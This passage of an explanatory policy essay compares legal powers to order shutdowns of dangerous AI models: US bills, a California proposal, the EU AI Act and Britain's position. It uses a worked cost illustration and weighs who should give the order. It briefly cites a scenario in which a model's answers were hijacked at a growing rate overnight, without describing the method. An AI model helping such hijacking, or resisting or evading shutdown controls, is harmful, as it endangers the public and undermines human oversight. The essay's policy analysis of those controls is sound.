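The words "compelling" and "imminent" may prevent justified shutdowns. In the illustration, a shutdown is worthwhile for society once the probability of disaster exceeds 2.9 per cent. Officials might have compelling evidence of a 5 per cent risk, but a judge could easily interpret the rule as requiring compelling evidence that the disaster will happen. The state would then lose in nearly all the cases where a shutdown is worthwhile. Legislators could avoid this by stating in the law that a small chance of an enormous loss is enough to justify a shutdown order.

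None of this is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them on it. Congress might limit what California can require of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on them for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. That list doesn't mention shutdown orders. If California could order a shutdown but couldn't require audits and reports, its officials would have trouble knowing when to order one.

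### Europe and Britain

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models as part of enforcing the EU AI Act. It can also demand information and evaluate models. A provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

The developer in the illustration earns $1bn a week from its model, or $52bn a year, so the fine could reach about $1.6bn. That is well above the penalty needed with a fallback but well below the penalty needed without one. The fine also grows with the company's revenue, unlike the $20m a day in the American bill. The comparison understates the fine's deterrent effect, because a developer that obeyed would lose only its European sales.

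Withdrawing a model from the European market would remove only part of the danger. If the model can attack computers over the internet, people outside Europe could still use it against European targets. The procedure also suits slow disputes better than emergencies, because the Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company and must hear the company's side before imposing a fine.

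Britain has no comparable system. Its government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls the legal grounds on which governments can order a shutdown "muddled and fragmented". British export law could cover AI, but it mainly exists to stop dangerous technology from leaving the country. A British order could cut off British users but would be much harder to enforce against an American company's service elsewhere.

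### Who should give the order

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what, and when. The decision-makers proposed so far range from the developer to a federal judge. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to go to court for an order.

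| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could order a stop | Would the stop have to wait for a court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Kennedy's bill | Announced in September | The developer | No |
| SB 53 | In force in California | The developer | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No |
| California's new proposal | Recommendation | State officials | No, but a judge could suspend it |
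| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission | No, but a judge could suspend it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | A federal judge | Yes |

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wants the law to require a kill switch but let the company control it. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his plan. Company control has advantages, because a developer knows its model best and can act as soon as it sees a problem. But Kennedy's approach doesn't change what a developer would lose by shutting down its model, so the developer in the illustration would still leave the model running despite having a working switch.

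The White House accord of September 2026 also leaves the decision with companies. President Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, as AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump calls this approach "self-policing". An auditor might warn that a model was dangerous, but the company would be free to ignore the warning.

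The main argument for Lieu's bill is that an official can consider harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. This assumes that the official wants to protect the public. The Secretary of Homeland Security answers to the president, who may have other reasons to hurt an AI company. In another dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, an administration could threaten to declare a minor fault to be a loss of control. The company might give in before anyone issued an order, leaving nothing for a court to review.

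In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says the bill is more likely to be misused than to stop an emergency. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the rules require and no longer compete to do better. This second worry seems weaker for off switches than for safety in general. A company gains few customers by having a better off switch than its rivals, so the law has little competition to discourage.

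An official could also misuse the power by failing to use it. The bill permits the Secretary to order a shutdown but does not require it, and AP describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. Even a conscientious official might hesitate if customers had no fallback, the same problem as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. To make shutdown orders credible, legislators would have to require fallback models rather than leave them as something for DHS to consider.

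A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission with the power to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. A commission could be less exposed to daily politics than a cabinet secretary, depending on who could appoint and dismiss its members.

Anthropic's draft is attractive as a protection against misuse because a judge has no share in the developer's revenue and doesn't work for the president. The proposal is also unsurprising from a company that lost two models because of a letter that gave no details of the danger. The drawback is delay. Suppose the danger in the illustration is spread evenly over the three weeks. Each day that the model runs does about $0.24bn of expected harm, and each day of shutdown costs society about $0.14bn, so waiting for a judge has a net cost of about $0.1bn a day. A two-day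 wait might be acceptable if it prevents misuse of the power. But in O'Brien and colleagues' night-time scenario, the share of hijacked answers doubled within an hour, and waiting two days for a hearing would be far too slow.

Legislators could combine the two approaches. An official could order a shutdown immediately, but the order would lapse after, say, three days unless a judge extended it. American judges already issue temporary restraining orders, which work similarly. The government would have to go to court to continue a shutdown, whereas under California's proposal the developer would have to go to court to end one. Under such a law, officials in June would have had to defend their evidence to a judge within days to keep the controls on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days.

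Developers would also have less reason to fight a short shutdown order, because three days offline would cost them far less than three weeks. The judge would still need evidence about the model, and the company would hold most of it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company could wait 15 days before reporting anything.
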